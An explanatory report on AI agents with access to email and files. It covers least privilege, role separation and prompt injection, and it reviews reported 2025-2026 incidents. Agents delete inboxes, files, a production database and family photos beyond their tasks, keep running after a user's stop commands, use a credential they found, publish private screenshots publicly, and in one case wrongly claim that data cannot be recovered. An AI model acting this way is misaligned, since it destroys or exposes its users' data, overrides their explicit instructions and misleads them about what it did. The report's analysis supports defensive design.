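# AI agents with access to email and files: deletion, data leakage and the separation of roles in software

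## How AI assistants reach mail and files, and what separate roles would mean

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools over several steps. Many people now give agents access to their email and files, so that they can make a request in ordinary English ("find the March invoice and send it to the accountant") and the agent will search for the invoice, read it and send it. The same access lets an agent delete things the user wanted to keep, or pass private text to someone who should not have it. Role separation is the proposal to divide this work among software components with different permissions, so that, for example, the component that reads incoming mail cannot delete or send anything.

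OWASP, a non-profit body that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, calls the underlying problem "excessive agency". Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* lists the causes as too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. Practitioners have grown more worried about the problem, which rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of the list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

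### From a sentence to a changed mailbox

An email agent consists of a model, a harness and tools, and it works on a service. The model produces text. The harness is the program around the model. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its command-line agent, describes the harness as the layer that provides the tools and manages the model's input. A tool is a named operation, such as searching a mailbox or moving a message. The service is the system that holds the mail, such as Gmail or Outlook.

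When a user asks an assistant to "put last month's newsletters in the trash", the harness sends the model this request and a list of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call request, a short block of structured text that names a tool (search) and its arguments (newsletters, last month). This text does not itself change the mailbox. The harness checks it against any rules it has, may ask the user, and sends the search to the mail service with a credential. The service checks the credential and returns, say, 140 messages. The harness adds these to the model's working text and runs the model again. The model now requests the move-to-trash tool for the 140 messages. The harness and the service repeat their checks, and the service moves the messages. Anthropic describes the same cycle for its own agents. It ends when the model gives a final answer instead of another tool call.

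The model never accesses the mailbox directly. Its requests pass through two other pieces of software, and either can refuse them. A limit "outside the model" is set in one of those two pieces of software or, for files on the user's own machine, in the operating system.

Much of the industry now uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that began at Anthropic, as a common way to connect harnesses to thousands of services. A developer publishes a small program, called an MCP server, that offers a set of tools, and any compatible harness can call them. In July 2026 the project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Anthropic advertises in *What is Model Context Protocol?* that consumers can connect their tools "with no technical knowledge required".

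An MCP server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, and a harness can use the label to decide whether to ask the user first. The labels are only hints, and the protocol's maintainers warn in a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. For a guarantee, they recommend network controls or sandboxing, which means running a program in an environment that limits what it can reach.

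### Whose authority the agent uses

A cloud assistant runs on its maker's computers and reaches the mailbox with an access token, which the mail service issues when the user clicks "allow" on a consent screen. The token carries one or more scopes, which are named sets of permitted operations. If the scopes cover only reading, the service refuses any delete request, whatever led the model to produce it. Some services divide operations into finer scopes than others.

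A local agent runs on the user's own computer, usually under the user's own account. There may be no token or scope, and the operating system lets the agent do whatever that account is allowed to do. Anthropic writes in its guide: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." That includes deleting a folder with a command that bypasses the trash. It can also include reading a password or token that another program has left on the disk, which may let the agent into the mailbox without a consent screen. Unless somebody has set up a sandbox, only the harness can block these actions.

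### Instructions that vanish and instructions that strangers add

The easiest way to limit an agent is to give it a rule, such as "never delete anything without asking me." But the rule sits in the same working text as everything else in the session, and that text has a maximum length. As a long session approaches this length, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, which may leave out the rule. This process is called context compaction. In its documentation, Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in a project's main instruction file, which the harness reloads after each compaction.

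Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured the effect of losing a rule during compaction. Each test session began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a long stretch of harmless work and then a request that would break the rule. Chen ran nine such tasks on seven models. No model broke the rule while it was in view. After a single compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs overall, ranging from zero for one model to 59% for two others. In a further check on one model, it broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted the rule, and in none when the rule was put back into the same summary.

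Compaction did not weaken rules in the system message, which contains the operator's opening instructions and which harnesses commonly preserve, but violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was a standing instruction from the user. Chen deliberately made the summaries short and only simulated the tools, so 30% is not an estimate of how often this happens in daily use. Violations of the outside-email rule rose by 62 points, while attempts to delete a production database rose by only 14, because models tend to refuse to do that even without a rule. A user's instruction about which newsletters to keep looks much more like the email rule than the rule against deleting a database.

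Besides losing instructions through compaction, a model can wrongly treat text in an email, file or web page as an instruction. Writing text that exploits this is called prompt injection. In December 2025, the technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who signs as David C, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why this is hard to fix. Engineers fixed a similar flaw in databases by separating commands from data, but a language model has no such division. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the flaw.

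Attackers can easily reach a model through email, since anyone who knows the address can send it text. The programmer Simon Willison, whom the Model Context Protocol maintainers cite, lists three conditions for data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An email agent with full access to a mailbox meets all three, even if the user connects nothing else.

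### Older principles

Operating system designers met a version of this problem decades ago. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, kept usage statistics in its own directory and so had permission to write files there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could choose where the compiler wrote its debugging output, and when one of them gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it and the billing information was lost.

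A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. In Hardy's example, a compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to keep them apart. An email agent gets its access token from the user but may take instructions from whoever wrote the last message. David C argues that engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable". Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it, so that the program can use only what it has been given. For an email agent, the equivalent would be access to only the folder that needs tidying.

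Least privilege is the more general principle. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so the principle applies even to an agent that nobody is attacking. They also called for complete mediation, the rule that the system checks every access to every object, so that no request can bypass the limits.

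In role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to roles, and each person or program gets the permissions of the role it fills. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a similar arrangement at an airline, where a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings and a boarding agent may also print the passenger list.

Separation of duties means that no single party can both propose and approve a sensitive operation. Saltzer and Schroeder, who call this "separation of privilege", compare it to a bank's safe-deposit box, which opens only with two keys, so that one accident or deception is not enough. The similar term "privilege separation" refers to splitting a program into parts with different access, so that the part exposed to untrusted input can do little harm. In an email agent, one part might read the messages and return only a category for each, while another part, which never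 sees the text, moves them. Role separation covers both ideas. The proposer and approver must be independent, however. If both are language models that read the same poisoned email, one sentence in it might manipulate both.

### An inbox of 10,000 messages

Suppose a user asks an assistant to tidy an inbox of 10,000 messages. If the assistant holds a single token that allows everything, in the worst case it forwards all the messages to a stranger, writes to the user's contacts in the user's name, and then permanently deletes the mailbox, including the sent copies that would have shown what happened. If access is instead divided into levels, the worst case depends on which level the assistant has.

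| Access | Worst outcome | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | All 10,000 messages leak, if the agent has some other way out, such as a web tool; if not, the user gets a wrong summary | None for a leak |
| Read and draft | A mass of bad drafts, one of which the user sends without looking | Delete the drafts; a sent one is out |
| Read and move to trash | All 10,000 messages in the trash, and the user misses something urgent | Restore them, until the service empties the trash |
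| Read and delete for good | All 10,000 messages lost | A backup, if there is one |
| Read and send | Any message goes to any address, under the user's name | None |

These grades of access can't be ranked simply from least to most harmful. Read access is enough for a complete leak if the agent can also fetch web pages, even though it looks like the mildest grade. Sending is worse than deleting for a user with secrets, but deleting may be worse for one who needs the records. Nylas' *Prevent prompt injection*, a guide from a company that sells email software to developers, says a malicious draft takes one click to undo, which is true as long as the user reads drafts before sending them. Permission to move items to the trash is useful as a separate grade only if it excludes permission to empty the trash.

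OWASP also recommends limiting how fast an agent can send email. At 50 emails an hour, an agent would need 200 hours to forward the inbox's 10,000 messages one at a time, which gives somebody more than a week to notice. The agent could put many messages into one email, so the limit would also have to count the messages inside each email.

To tidy an inbox, an assistant needs permission to read messages and move them to the trash, but not to send mail or delete it permanently. An assistant with only those two permissions and no access to the web could still discard the wrong messages, but they would be in the trash folder rather than permanently deleted.

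### The claim and its rivals

The claim to be tested is that limits set outside the model cap the damage whatever the model does. David C makes a similar argument, that designers should focus on safeguards that contain no language model and constrain what the system can do, and worry less about keeping malicious text away from the model. David C also cites a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. For example, a stranger has no right to delete a user's mail, so a model reading a stranger's email should not be allowed to delete mail either.

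Taken narrowly, the claim is true almost by definition. If the service refuses every delete request made with a certain token, an agent with only that token can't delete anything. This doesn't help if the agent can reach the same mail another way, or if its job requires the dangerous permission. A user who wants old messages permanently deleted has to let some program delete them, and that program could delete the wrong ones.

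Someone also has to know in advance which permissions a task needs. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions once, whereas an agent's purpose changes with each request. Their example is a request to comment on one item in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent should be able only to open that item and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same item, the agent needs different permissions, but the session text from which software might infer them already contains words written by outsiders. Wiping the session would be safe, but the agent would lose everything it had learned.

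The same researchers sort defences into those in the model, those in the surrounding system and those that rely on the user, and they expect a robust product to combine them. Agent developers still have to decide which to depend on most, and there are serious alternatives to strict limits on access.

The most optimistic option is to wait for better models. Chen's results give this some support, since every model followed the rule as long as the rule was in its context. Christodorescu and colleagues reply that training can only make a model likely to follow a rule, and can't guarantee it. If a check is right 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% of cases it gets wrong. Even without an attacker, a model that misjudges one message in a hundred will misjudge about 100 in an inbox of 10,000.

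Human approval is the second alternative. OWASP recommends it for high-impact actions, and Model Context Protocol tools can pause mid-call for the user's confirmation. In the inbox example, the user would have to answer either thousands of requests or one very large one. Anthropic has moved away from constant approval requests. Recent versions of Claude Code start by default in a mode where an automated classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky.

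Another approach is to let the agent make mistakes but make them easy to reverse. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version. According to Anthropic, this covers only changes to files, and the harness cannot save a copy of a remote system in the same way. For mail, the trash folder allows similar recovery as long as the agent cannot empty it. Recovery is a good answer to deletion, perhaps the best where it is available, but it does not help once a stranger has read a leaked message.

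## Reported cases of deletion

In 2026 the press reported several cases in which an AI agent deleted mail or files that its user wanted to keep. Five are well enough known to compare, though the evidence ranges from a victim's own screenshots to a newspaper's unnamed sources, whose account the company involved contradicts. In all five accounts, the agent was doing an ordinary job for the person who ran it, and no attacker was involved.

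### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. According to Gizmodo, she ran the agent on a Mac mini and gave it access to her email. She started with a small test inbox. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent handled that inbox well for weeks and that she came to trust it.

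Yue then connected her real inbox. She asked the agent to check it too and suggest what it would archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to." The inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, and Yue wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" during the compaction. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about the incident.

Yue's screenshots show the agent running terminal commands against Gmail. Some of the commands include comments, which are notes that the computer ignores. One comment introduces a "nuclear option" to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except messages on a keep list. Another reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old." At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands. She could not stop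 it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb".

Yue's posts do not explain why her messages had no effect. The harness may have held them until the model finished its current run of tool calls, so that the model never had them in its working text while it was deleting, or the harness may have delivered them and the model carried on anyway. In both cases, her messages could stop the deletion only if the model acted on them, and it was already acting against her wishes. Shutting down the program on the Mac mini did not depend on the model. Cancelling the agent's access token would not have either, and users can often do that from a phone, in their mail service's account settings.

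Accounts differ on how many emails Yue lost. TechBriefly (2026) reported 200. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, gives "hundreds", and Gizmodo wrote that the agent deleted her entire inbox. Yue gave no number in the posts that Willison quotes. Her screenshots don't fit well with Gizmodo's account, since the "nuclear" command was meant to spare recent mail and everything on the keep list. They also suggest that the loss was less final than the headlines implied. If that command did what its comment described, it moved the messages to Gmail's trash folder, where she could have restored them. She doesn't mention in those posts whether she did.

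Her diagnosis is plausible and fits Chen's experiments, in which models followed a user's rule while it was in their context and often broke it after a compaction. But the posts do not include the harness's summary, so nobody else can check that the condition was missing from it.

If she is right, the weeks of good behaviour on the test inbox were much weaker evidence of reliability than they seemed. The inbox was too small to fill the model's working text, so the trial could not reveal a fault that appears only when that text overflows. A bigger test inbox might have revealed it, but more weeks on the same one would not have.

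According to 3DTested, the agent afterwards added the rule to its own memory file, whose contents survive compaction. Commenters suggested other measures, including a longer working text, tighter limits on the damage the agent could do, and a second OpenClaw to watch the first. Of all these measures, only the limits would still work if the model disregarded its instructions, which include any rule in its memory file. A longer working text would only delay compaction until the inbox grew. A second agent might make the same mistakes, and it would need the power to halt the first, which Yue did not have from her phone.

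### William Baude's syllabus

In early November 2026, William Baude, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Chicago, gave Claude a small job on some old class notes and went to lunch. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) reproduces his post from the next day: "Claude deleted a year of con law lecture notes and my current syllabus."

The fullest account is Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026). Baude said he had asked Claude only to update the page numbers in old class notes. In a message that Baude captured in a screenshot, Claude said it had deleted the final syllabus for autumn 2026 and all the 2023 class notes in the top-level folder. It had found one wrong page reference but had not edited the notes.

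Claude reported the deletion before Baude had noticed it, and asked whether he could recover the files through Dropbox, the file-syncing service, or whether it should attempt a recovery itself. In Sina's Chinese translation of its message, the files had not yet been recovered, but in PC Format's Polish translation they were unrecoverable. Sina's version fits better with the question about Dropbox and with the outcome, since Baude restored everything.

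It is unclear how much access Claude had. Cross (2026) points out in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that neither the model nor the interface is public, so the cause could be a misread instruction, a bug in the file tools or overly broad permissions. Claude could at least delete files where Baude kept his old notes and his current syllabus, which is more access than correcting page numbers requires.

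Dropbox's version history, which keeps deleted files and earlier versions for a time, saved Baude's files. Syncing alone would not have been enough, because a syncing service copies deletions to the other devices along with other changes. Cross concludes that a safety net must be outside the agent's reach, and describes Dropbox's history as something Claude could not have touched. The general advice is sound, but Claude may have been able to reach the history in this case, since an agent on the user's own computer can sometimes operate a browser in which the user is logged in to Dropbox. The history may have survived because Claude never tried to erase it.

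### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

On 25 September 2026, TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project in 103 seconds. The story comes from a single Reddit post, which its author has since deleted, and Cross notes that nobody has independently verified it.

The agent's job was to repair software that analyses historical stock-options data. Most of the work went well, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, which summarises TechRadar's report. Then the agent had to rebuild a testing environment that worked on a copy of the project. Cross quotes the developer's instruction: "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original."

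The agent mishandled Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to folders elsewhere. Suppose the test copy contains a junction named "data" that points to the data folder of the live project. A program that clears out the copy must recognise "data" as a junction and remove only the pointer to leave the live files intact. The agent instead treated junctions as ordinary folders, went inside and deleted the original files. It may even have been trying to obey the developer, since the file paths it saw would have begun with the name of the copy.

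The deletion also wrecked the project's local Git repository, which kept earlier versions of the code so that developers could go back to them. The agent had access to those versions too, so the developer lost them along with the current files.

One deleted post is weak evidence, but the mechanism is ordinary and other users have described similar accidents. cc-safe-setup, a page that promotes a safety add-on for Claude Code, lists a report in which Claude followed a junction out of a project and deleted the user's entire personal directory. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes the loss of about 240 GB to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user had redirected standard Windows folders, such as Downloads and Documents, to a second drive, then asked Codex to move some source code to that drive. It is unclear whether the redirected folders confused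 the agent. Both reports are also users' own accounts, and alarming cases help cc-safe-setup promote its add-on. They still make the September story easier to believe, and the Codex report suggests that such accidents are not limited to one company's models.

### A company database in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on a Claude model, deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds, according to the news aggregator gentic.news. A production database is the live one that a company's customers depend on.

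According to Cross, the agent was troubleshooting a staging environment, a test copy of a live system, when it found an infrastructure token. It then reportedly deleted PocketOS's production data and the backups. Cross does not say what instructions the agent had or whether the company recovered anything.

The task concerned only the staging system, but the agent found a token that evidently also worked on the live system and the backups. This made the risk high, even though the task itself appeared to carry little. The agent's actual access included every credential it could find while working, regardless of what the company had meant to give it. Backups that the same token can reach protect a company from a failed disk, but not from a program that holds the token.

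The deletions happened too quickly for anyone to step in. Yue had a few minutes to message her agent, the developer in the September case had 103 seconds, and PocketOS had nine seconds. At such speeds, a person can prevent a deletion only by refusing the command before it runs.

### A television season

The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported on 14 October 2026 that an AI agent had erased an entire season of The Challenge Sverige, a reality show in which celebrities compete in physical contests. The premiere was a month away. According to *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), Aftonbladet's sources claimed that the production company had given an agent access to the server that held the finished edit, and that the agent had permanently deleted the whole project, including hundreds of days of work. The broadcaster TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about any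 AI.

On the same day, Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) described the claims of AI deletion as disputed. TV4 soon rejected them outright and, according to Prada's *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (2026), attributed the loss to human error and a failed backup. Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026) adds that TV4's internal investigation found no AI involvement. The raw footage survived, but the show had to be edited again, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027.

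Some coverage claimed more than its evidence supported. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* continues with the unqualified claim that an agent "wiped the finished season". The article acknowledges that there were no reports of the agent's role on the server and cites TV4's explanation, "the human factor".

That phrase could describe a person who carelessly let an agent loose, but the finding Priestley reports rules this out. Aftonbladet's sources could still be right, since a broadcaster may prefer a dull explanation to an embarrassing one. But the sources are anonymous, TV4's programme director denied the story under her own name, and neither Örn nor Priestley identifies the agent that supposedly did it. There is good evidence that the edit was lost but not that an agent caused the loss, so the case should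 not be counted as a deletion by AI unless better evidence appears.

### What an agent's explanation is worth

Claude's apology to Baude included the line "I deleted your files through my own carelessness", which Tom's Hardware quoted in the headline of *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. The apology is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. When a user asks a language model why it deleted something, the model produces an answer that fits the conversation so far. It can draw on the text of the session, or on whatever compaction has left of that text, but it has no separate record of the process that made it choose one command over another. An apology for carelessness suits an angry user whatever the real cause was, so it doesn't help decide between Cross's three candidates.

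An agent can also be wrong about plain facts. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database during a freeze on changes and told him the data could not be recovered. Lemkin then restored it with Replit's rollback function.

An explanation deserves more trust when it points to a record that other people can check. Willison (2025) quotes such an explanation from December 2025, after Claude Code had deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. Claude found a command in the log that deleted three project folders and then "~/", shorthand for the user's entire home directory. Anyone who knows the shorthand can confirm that this command would destroy the files, but it remains unknown why the model added "~/".

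The log matters because quite different errors can cause the same loss, and an apology for carelessness would not show which error occurred. Docker, a company that sells software for isolating programs, describes a report from the previous month in which Claude Code had created a folder named "~". When it later tried to remove that folder, the computer interpreted the name as shorthand for the home directory and deleted that instead. Here the model had left out the quotation marks that would have made the computer treat "~" as a name, whereas in the other case it had added an item to a list where it did not belong.

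News coverage of these cases offers less confirmation than its volume suggests, because several articles may rest on one witness. PC Format drew on Tom's Hardware, SC Media UK on TechRadar, and TechRadar on a post that no longer exists. The selection is also skewed, since few people post about an agent that tidied a folder correctly, and an alignment director who cannot stop her own agent will get more coverage than an accountant with the same loss. A well-documented case can show that something is possible and how it happened, but collections of incidents are needed to estimate how common such causes are.

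### The reply that users were careless

Many readers blamed the victims. Commenters lectured Yue about the dangers of giving an agent so much access, and developers on Reddit criticised the owner of the 48,218 files for having no remote backup.

A copy of the repository on a remote host such as GitHub would have made the September loss a minor problem. Baude effectively had such a copy and lost nothing permanently. A working backup would also have saved the edit of The Challenge Sverige, whoever or whatever deleted it.

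Yet it is hard to call Yue careless in the ordinary sense. She works on controlling AI systems, had tested the agent for weeks on unimportant mail, and had explicitly told it not to act. Her mistake was to rely on an instruction when she could have withheld permission. Companies now offer agents to people with no technical knowledge, and there is little reason to expect them to do better. Anthropic released sandboxing for Claude Code in October 2025, but gentic.news lists it as still opt-in, so users who are less aware of the danger are less likely to turn it on.

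Keeping backups also requires limiting access, since a backup helps against an agent only if the agent can't delete it. PocketOS had backups and the September developer had a Git history, but both were lost along with the data because the agent could reach them.

### Which limits would have prevented the losses

Three limits recur in discussions of these cases: denying the agent permission to delete, confining it to a smaller area such as one folder or one system, and adding a trash stage that it cannot empty. The table applies each limit to the facts as reported.

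| Case | No right to delete | Narrower boundary | Trash stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | Yes, if it also covers moving mail to the trash; the task was only to make suggestions | No; the agent deleted mail from the very inbox that Yue wanted it to review | Repairs the loss; her screenshots suggest that one existed |
| Baude's files | Yes, if the agent could still edit | Partly; it could have protected the syllabus, but perhaps not the old notes | Repairs the loss; Dropbox's history did this job |
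| 48,218 files | Yes, but the agent may have needed to delete old test files | Yes, if the boundary takes account of junctions | Repairs the loss, if commands cannot bypass it |
| PocketOS database | Yes, if the limit applies to the token | Yes, if the token works only on the staging system | Repairs the loss, if the token cannot empty it |
| Television edit | No, if TV4 is right that no agent was involved | No, for the same reason | Perhaps; it would also cover a person's mistake |

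The clearest case is Yue's, where the agent only needed to read mail to suggest what to delete. With a read-only token, it could still have run the searches in her screenshots, but the mail service would have rejected its commands to trash messages, even though the instruction had been lost.

Baude's case is harder because his agent had to change files. Editing and deleting are difficult to separate on an ordinary computer. Many programs save a document by replacing the old file with a new one, and an agent that can edit a file can also erase its contents. A ban on deletion would have stopped what Claude reportedly did, but a version history would also make erased contents recoverable.

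Whether software could have prevented the deletion of the 48,218 files depends on how it enforces the boundary between the test copy and the live project. A harness that only compares path names would have made the same mistake as the agent and allowed the deletions, because the paths appeared to be inside the test copy. If the agent runs under a separate account without permission to change the live project, the operating system refuses the deletion whichever path the agent uses to reach the files. This would have enforced the developer's instruction not to touch the original, however the agent interpreted it.

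At PocketOS, limits on the agent's own account would have done little once the agent had the token. The company needed to limit what the token could do or store it where the agent would not find it.

In another case, deletion was part of the agent's task. Nick Davidov, who founded a venture capital firm, asked Anthropic's general-purpose agent Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. According to Docker, the agent used terminal commands to delete a folder with 15 years of family photos, between 15,000 and 27,000 files. Davidov could not have withheld the right to delete without giving up part of the task. Restricting the agent to certain folders would not have helped either if the photos and the temporary files were on the same desktop. Terminal commands usually bypass the trash, so a trash stage would have helped only if it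 worked at a lower level than those commands, for example in a file system that can undo changes.

According to TV4, a person deleted the edit of The Challenge Sverige. If so, no restriction on agents would have saved it, but a trash stage on the server might have.

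## Reported cases of data exposed without an attacker

Users usually notice when an agent deletes their files, but they may never learn that someone else has read an exposed file, because it stays where it was. It therefore matters whether a report describes data that the wrong person could see or data that they are known to have seen. A file on a public web page, for example, is exposed even if nobody has ever opened it. In most known cases, there is good evidence that the wrong person could see the data but little or none that they did.

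An assistant can leak data during ordinary work as well as in response to hostile emails. It may search with an employee's full access rights and find a file that too many people can open. A safeguard may fail, or the assistant may publish something private because that is the easiest way to finish its task.

### Files that too many people can open

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails, chats and documents. Microsoft's documentation states that Copilot shows users only organisational data they already have permission to view, and leaves customers to set those permissions correctly. It adds that users must hold a specific right to view files the company has encrypted. An employee who asks about salaries should therefore get nothing from a payroll folder they couldn't open themselves. Copilot uses the employee's own authority for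 the employee's own request, so it is not a confused deputy in Hardy's sense here.

However, employees can often open far more than anyone intended. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, gives the usual reasons: sites open to the whole company, public links, and group access that nobody has reviewed in years. The TikTok is a comedy sketch in which an employee called Brenda asks Copilot for help with her goals for the next quarter. Copilot finds a restructuring plan marked "Don't Share" and suggests planning around losing her job in February. But Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that Zenity had seen "many cases" of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access to it.

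Bargury argues that companies have been relying on sensitive files being hard to find. An employee may always have been able to open the restructuring plan, but first had to find it among thousands of other files, and most people would give up or never start. Agents "don't get frustrated or tired." Ordinary search boxes had already made secrets easier to find for employees who went looking for them. Copilot can also expose secrets to employees who aren't looking, such as Brenda, who asked about her goals rather than layoffs.

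Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* defends Copilot by arguing that it only follows the permissions companies have set, so the failure is one of data management. The two sides largely agree on the facts. According to John, Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks for companies that adopt Copilot, and it advises administrators to look for overshared sites, clean up unused ones and make sure that every site has an owner. The two sides disagree about whether a permission nobody has reviewed should count as the company's decision. Bargury's argument is stronger, because a link that somebody created years ago to meet a deadline is poor evidence of what the company wants all its staff to know.

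The evidence of actual harm is weak, though. Bargury names no company or document, and Zenity sells software for policing AI agents. Copilot has plausibly shown some employees files they should not have seen, but the phrase "many cases" does not show how often this happens.

Narrower reading rights would solve the problem. A company can correct the permissions on every file, which is slow in an organisation with years of old sites, or it can give Copilot less access than the employee has. Petri recommends starting with the second option, by excluding the most obviously sensitive areas from Copilot's search, and then using Microsoft's administrative tools to find the rest. Employees could still open files in the excluded areas by hand. Limiting Copilot in this way is a simple form of role separation, since the assistant no longer inherits all of the employee's permissions. A separate right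 to publish would not help, because the disclosure happens in Copilot's answer to the person who asked.

### Labels that Copilot Chat ignored

Companies can also label individual emails as confidential and set a data loss prevention policy, a rule meant to stop software from processing items with that label. In early 2026 such a rule failed in Copilot Chat, the chatbot in Microsoft 365. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's service notice of 3 February (CW1226324), in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages from the Sent Items and Drafts folders "even though confidential labels are set in place." Other folders did not appear to be affected. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* quotes Microsoft confirming that Copilot was summarising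 the labelled messages.

Customers first reported the fault on 21 January. Microsoft began to release a fix in early February. CPO Magazine warns that the fault may have affected confidential emails from before 20 February. TechInformed found that public copies of the notice omit when the fault began, how many customers it affected and how many emails Copilot processed.

In its defence, Microsoft said Copilot had shown people only their own email. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft confirms Copilot bug let its AI read sensitive and confidential emails* quotes a company statement describing the affected messages as "authored by a user" and stored in that user's own folders. Turner's *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot* reports that the company also maintained nobody had gained unauthorised access.

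It was still a failure, because the companies had decided that Copilot should not process these messages for anyone, including their authors. One reason for such a rule is that a summary can lose the label, so an employee who pastes Copilot's answer into a document for a client may not realise that one sentence comes from a confidential draft.

The error is also relevant to the argument for limits outside the model, because the label rule was such a limit and it failed without any misbehaviour by the model. The check missed two folders, so it fell short of complete mediation. A limit in software is only as reliable as the code that enforces it, although engineers can at least find and repair a faulty check.

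The label rule was supposed to limit what Copilot could read, so a general recommendation to narrow reading rights doesn't help much. A cruder restriction might have worked. If the mail service had blocked Copilot from both folders entirely, the faulty label check would not have mattered, but Copilot could not have found an email that its user sent last week. A separate right to publish would again not have prevented the exposure.

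### Screenshots in public repositories

Coding agents have also put private images on the open internet. *PixelLeak*, a report of 29 September 2026 by the security company Glow, describes more than 13,000 internal images that Glow's researchers found on public pages of GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. The images came from developers at over 300 organisations, or 343 according to *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026).

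When a developer changes how a program looks, reviewers want to see pictures from before and after. A person can drag these pictures into the pull request, the page on which colleagues review a proposed change, but agents work from the command line. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, explains that GitHub's command-line program could add text to a pull request but not pictures. So the agents created new public repositories, which are project folders that anyone can view, uploaded the screenshots there and linked to them from the private pull request.

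At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent checked a fix to an internal billing screen and published screenshots containing a utility company's billing records. The screenshots were still public when Glow contacted the manufacturer. At a software vendor, agents working for several engineers began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill (a set of reusable instructions) to apply to every development task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with descriptions of features that were weeks or months from release.

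Glow reproduced the behaviour in its laboratory with Claude Code running the Opus 5 model. The researchers asked the agent to change the colour of a header in a Minesweeper game and show the result. The agent wrote that a new public repository was the "only way" to let reviewers see the images while keeping everything but the game's one file out of the private repository. Few developers would impose the one-file requirement, so the test was somewhat artificial. But the agent also wrote that images in the private repository would have appeared broken to reviewers, which is the problem real developers had. Even so, it could have told the developer that it could not attach the pictures.

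Glow sells security software and has a reason to publicise leaks, but its main evidence is unusually strong because the images were on public pages where the researchers could count them. It is less certain that agents chose to publish all of them. In around a third of the affected organisations, developers were running gitshot, a small tool that publishes screenshots for code review. Glow reports that agents found and used gitshot themselves at several large organisations, but people may have chosen it elsewhere.

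It is also not known who, besides Glow's researchers, saw the images. Their account of the cases identifies no other outsider, but anyone who knew where to look could have downloaded the utility company's records without the company noticing.

Making publishing a separate permission would have helped. If an agent's credentials do not allow it to make anything public, GitHub refuses to create a public repository, and the agent has to find a private route or go back to the developer. Restricting what the agents could read would not have helped, because they had to see the screens they were checking.

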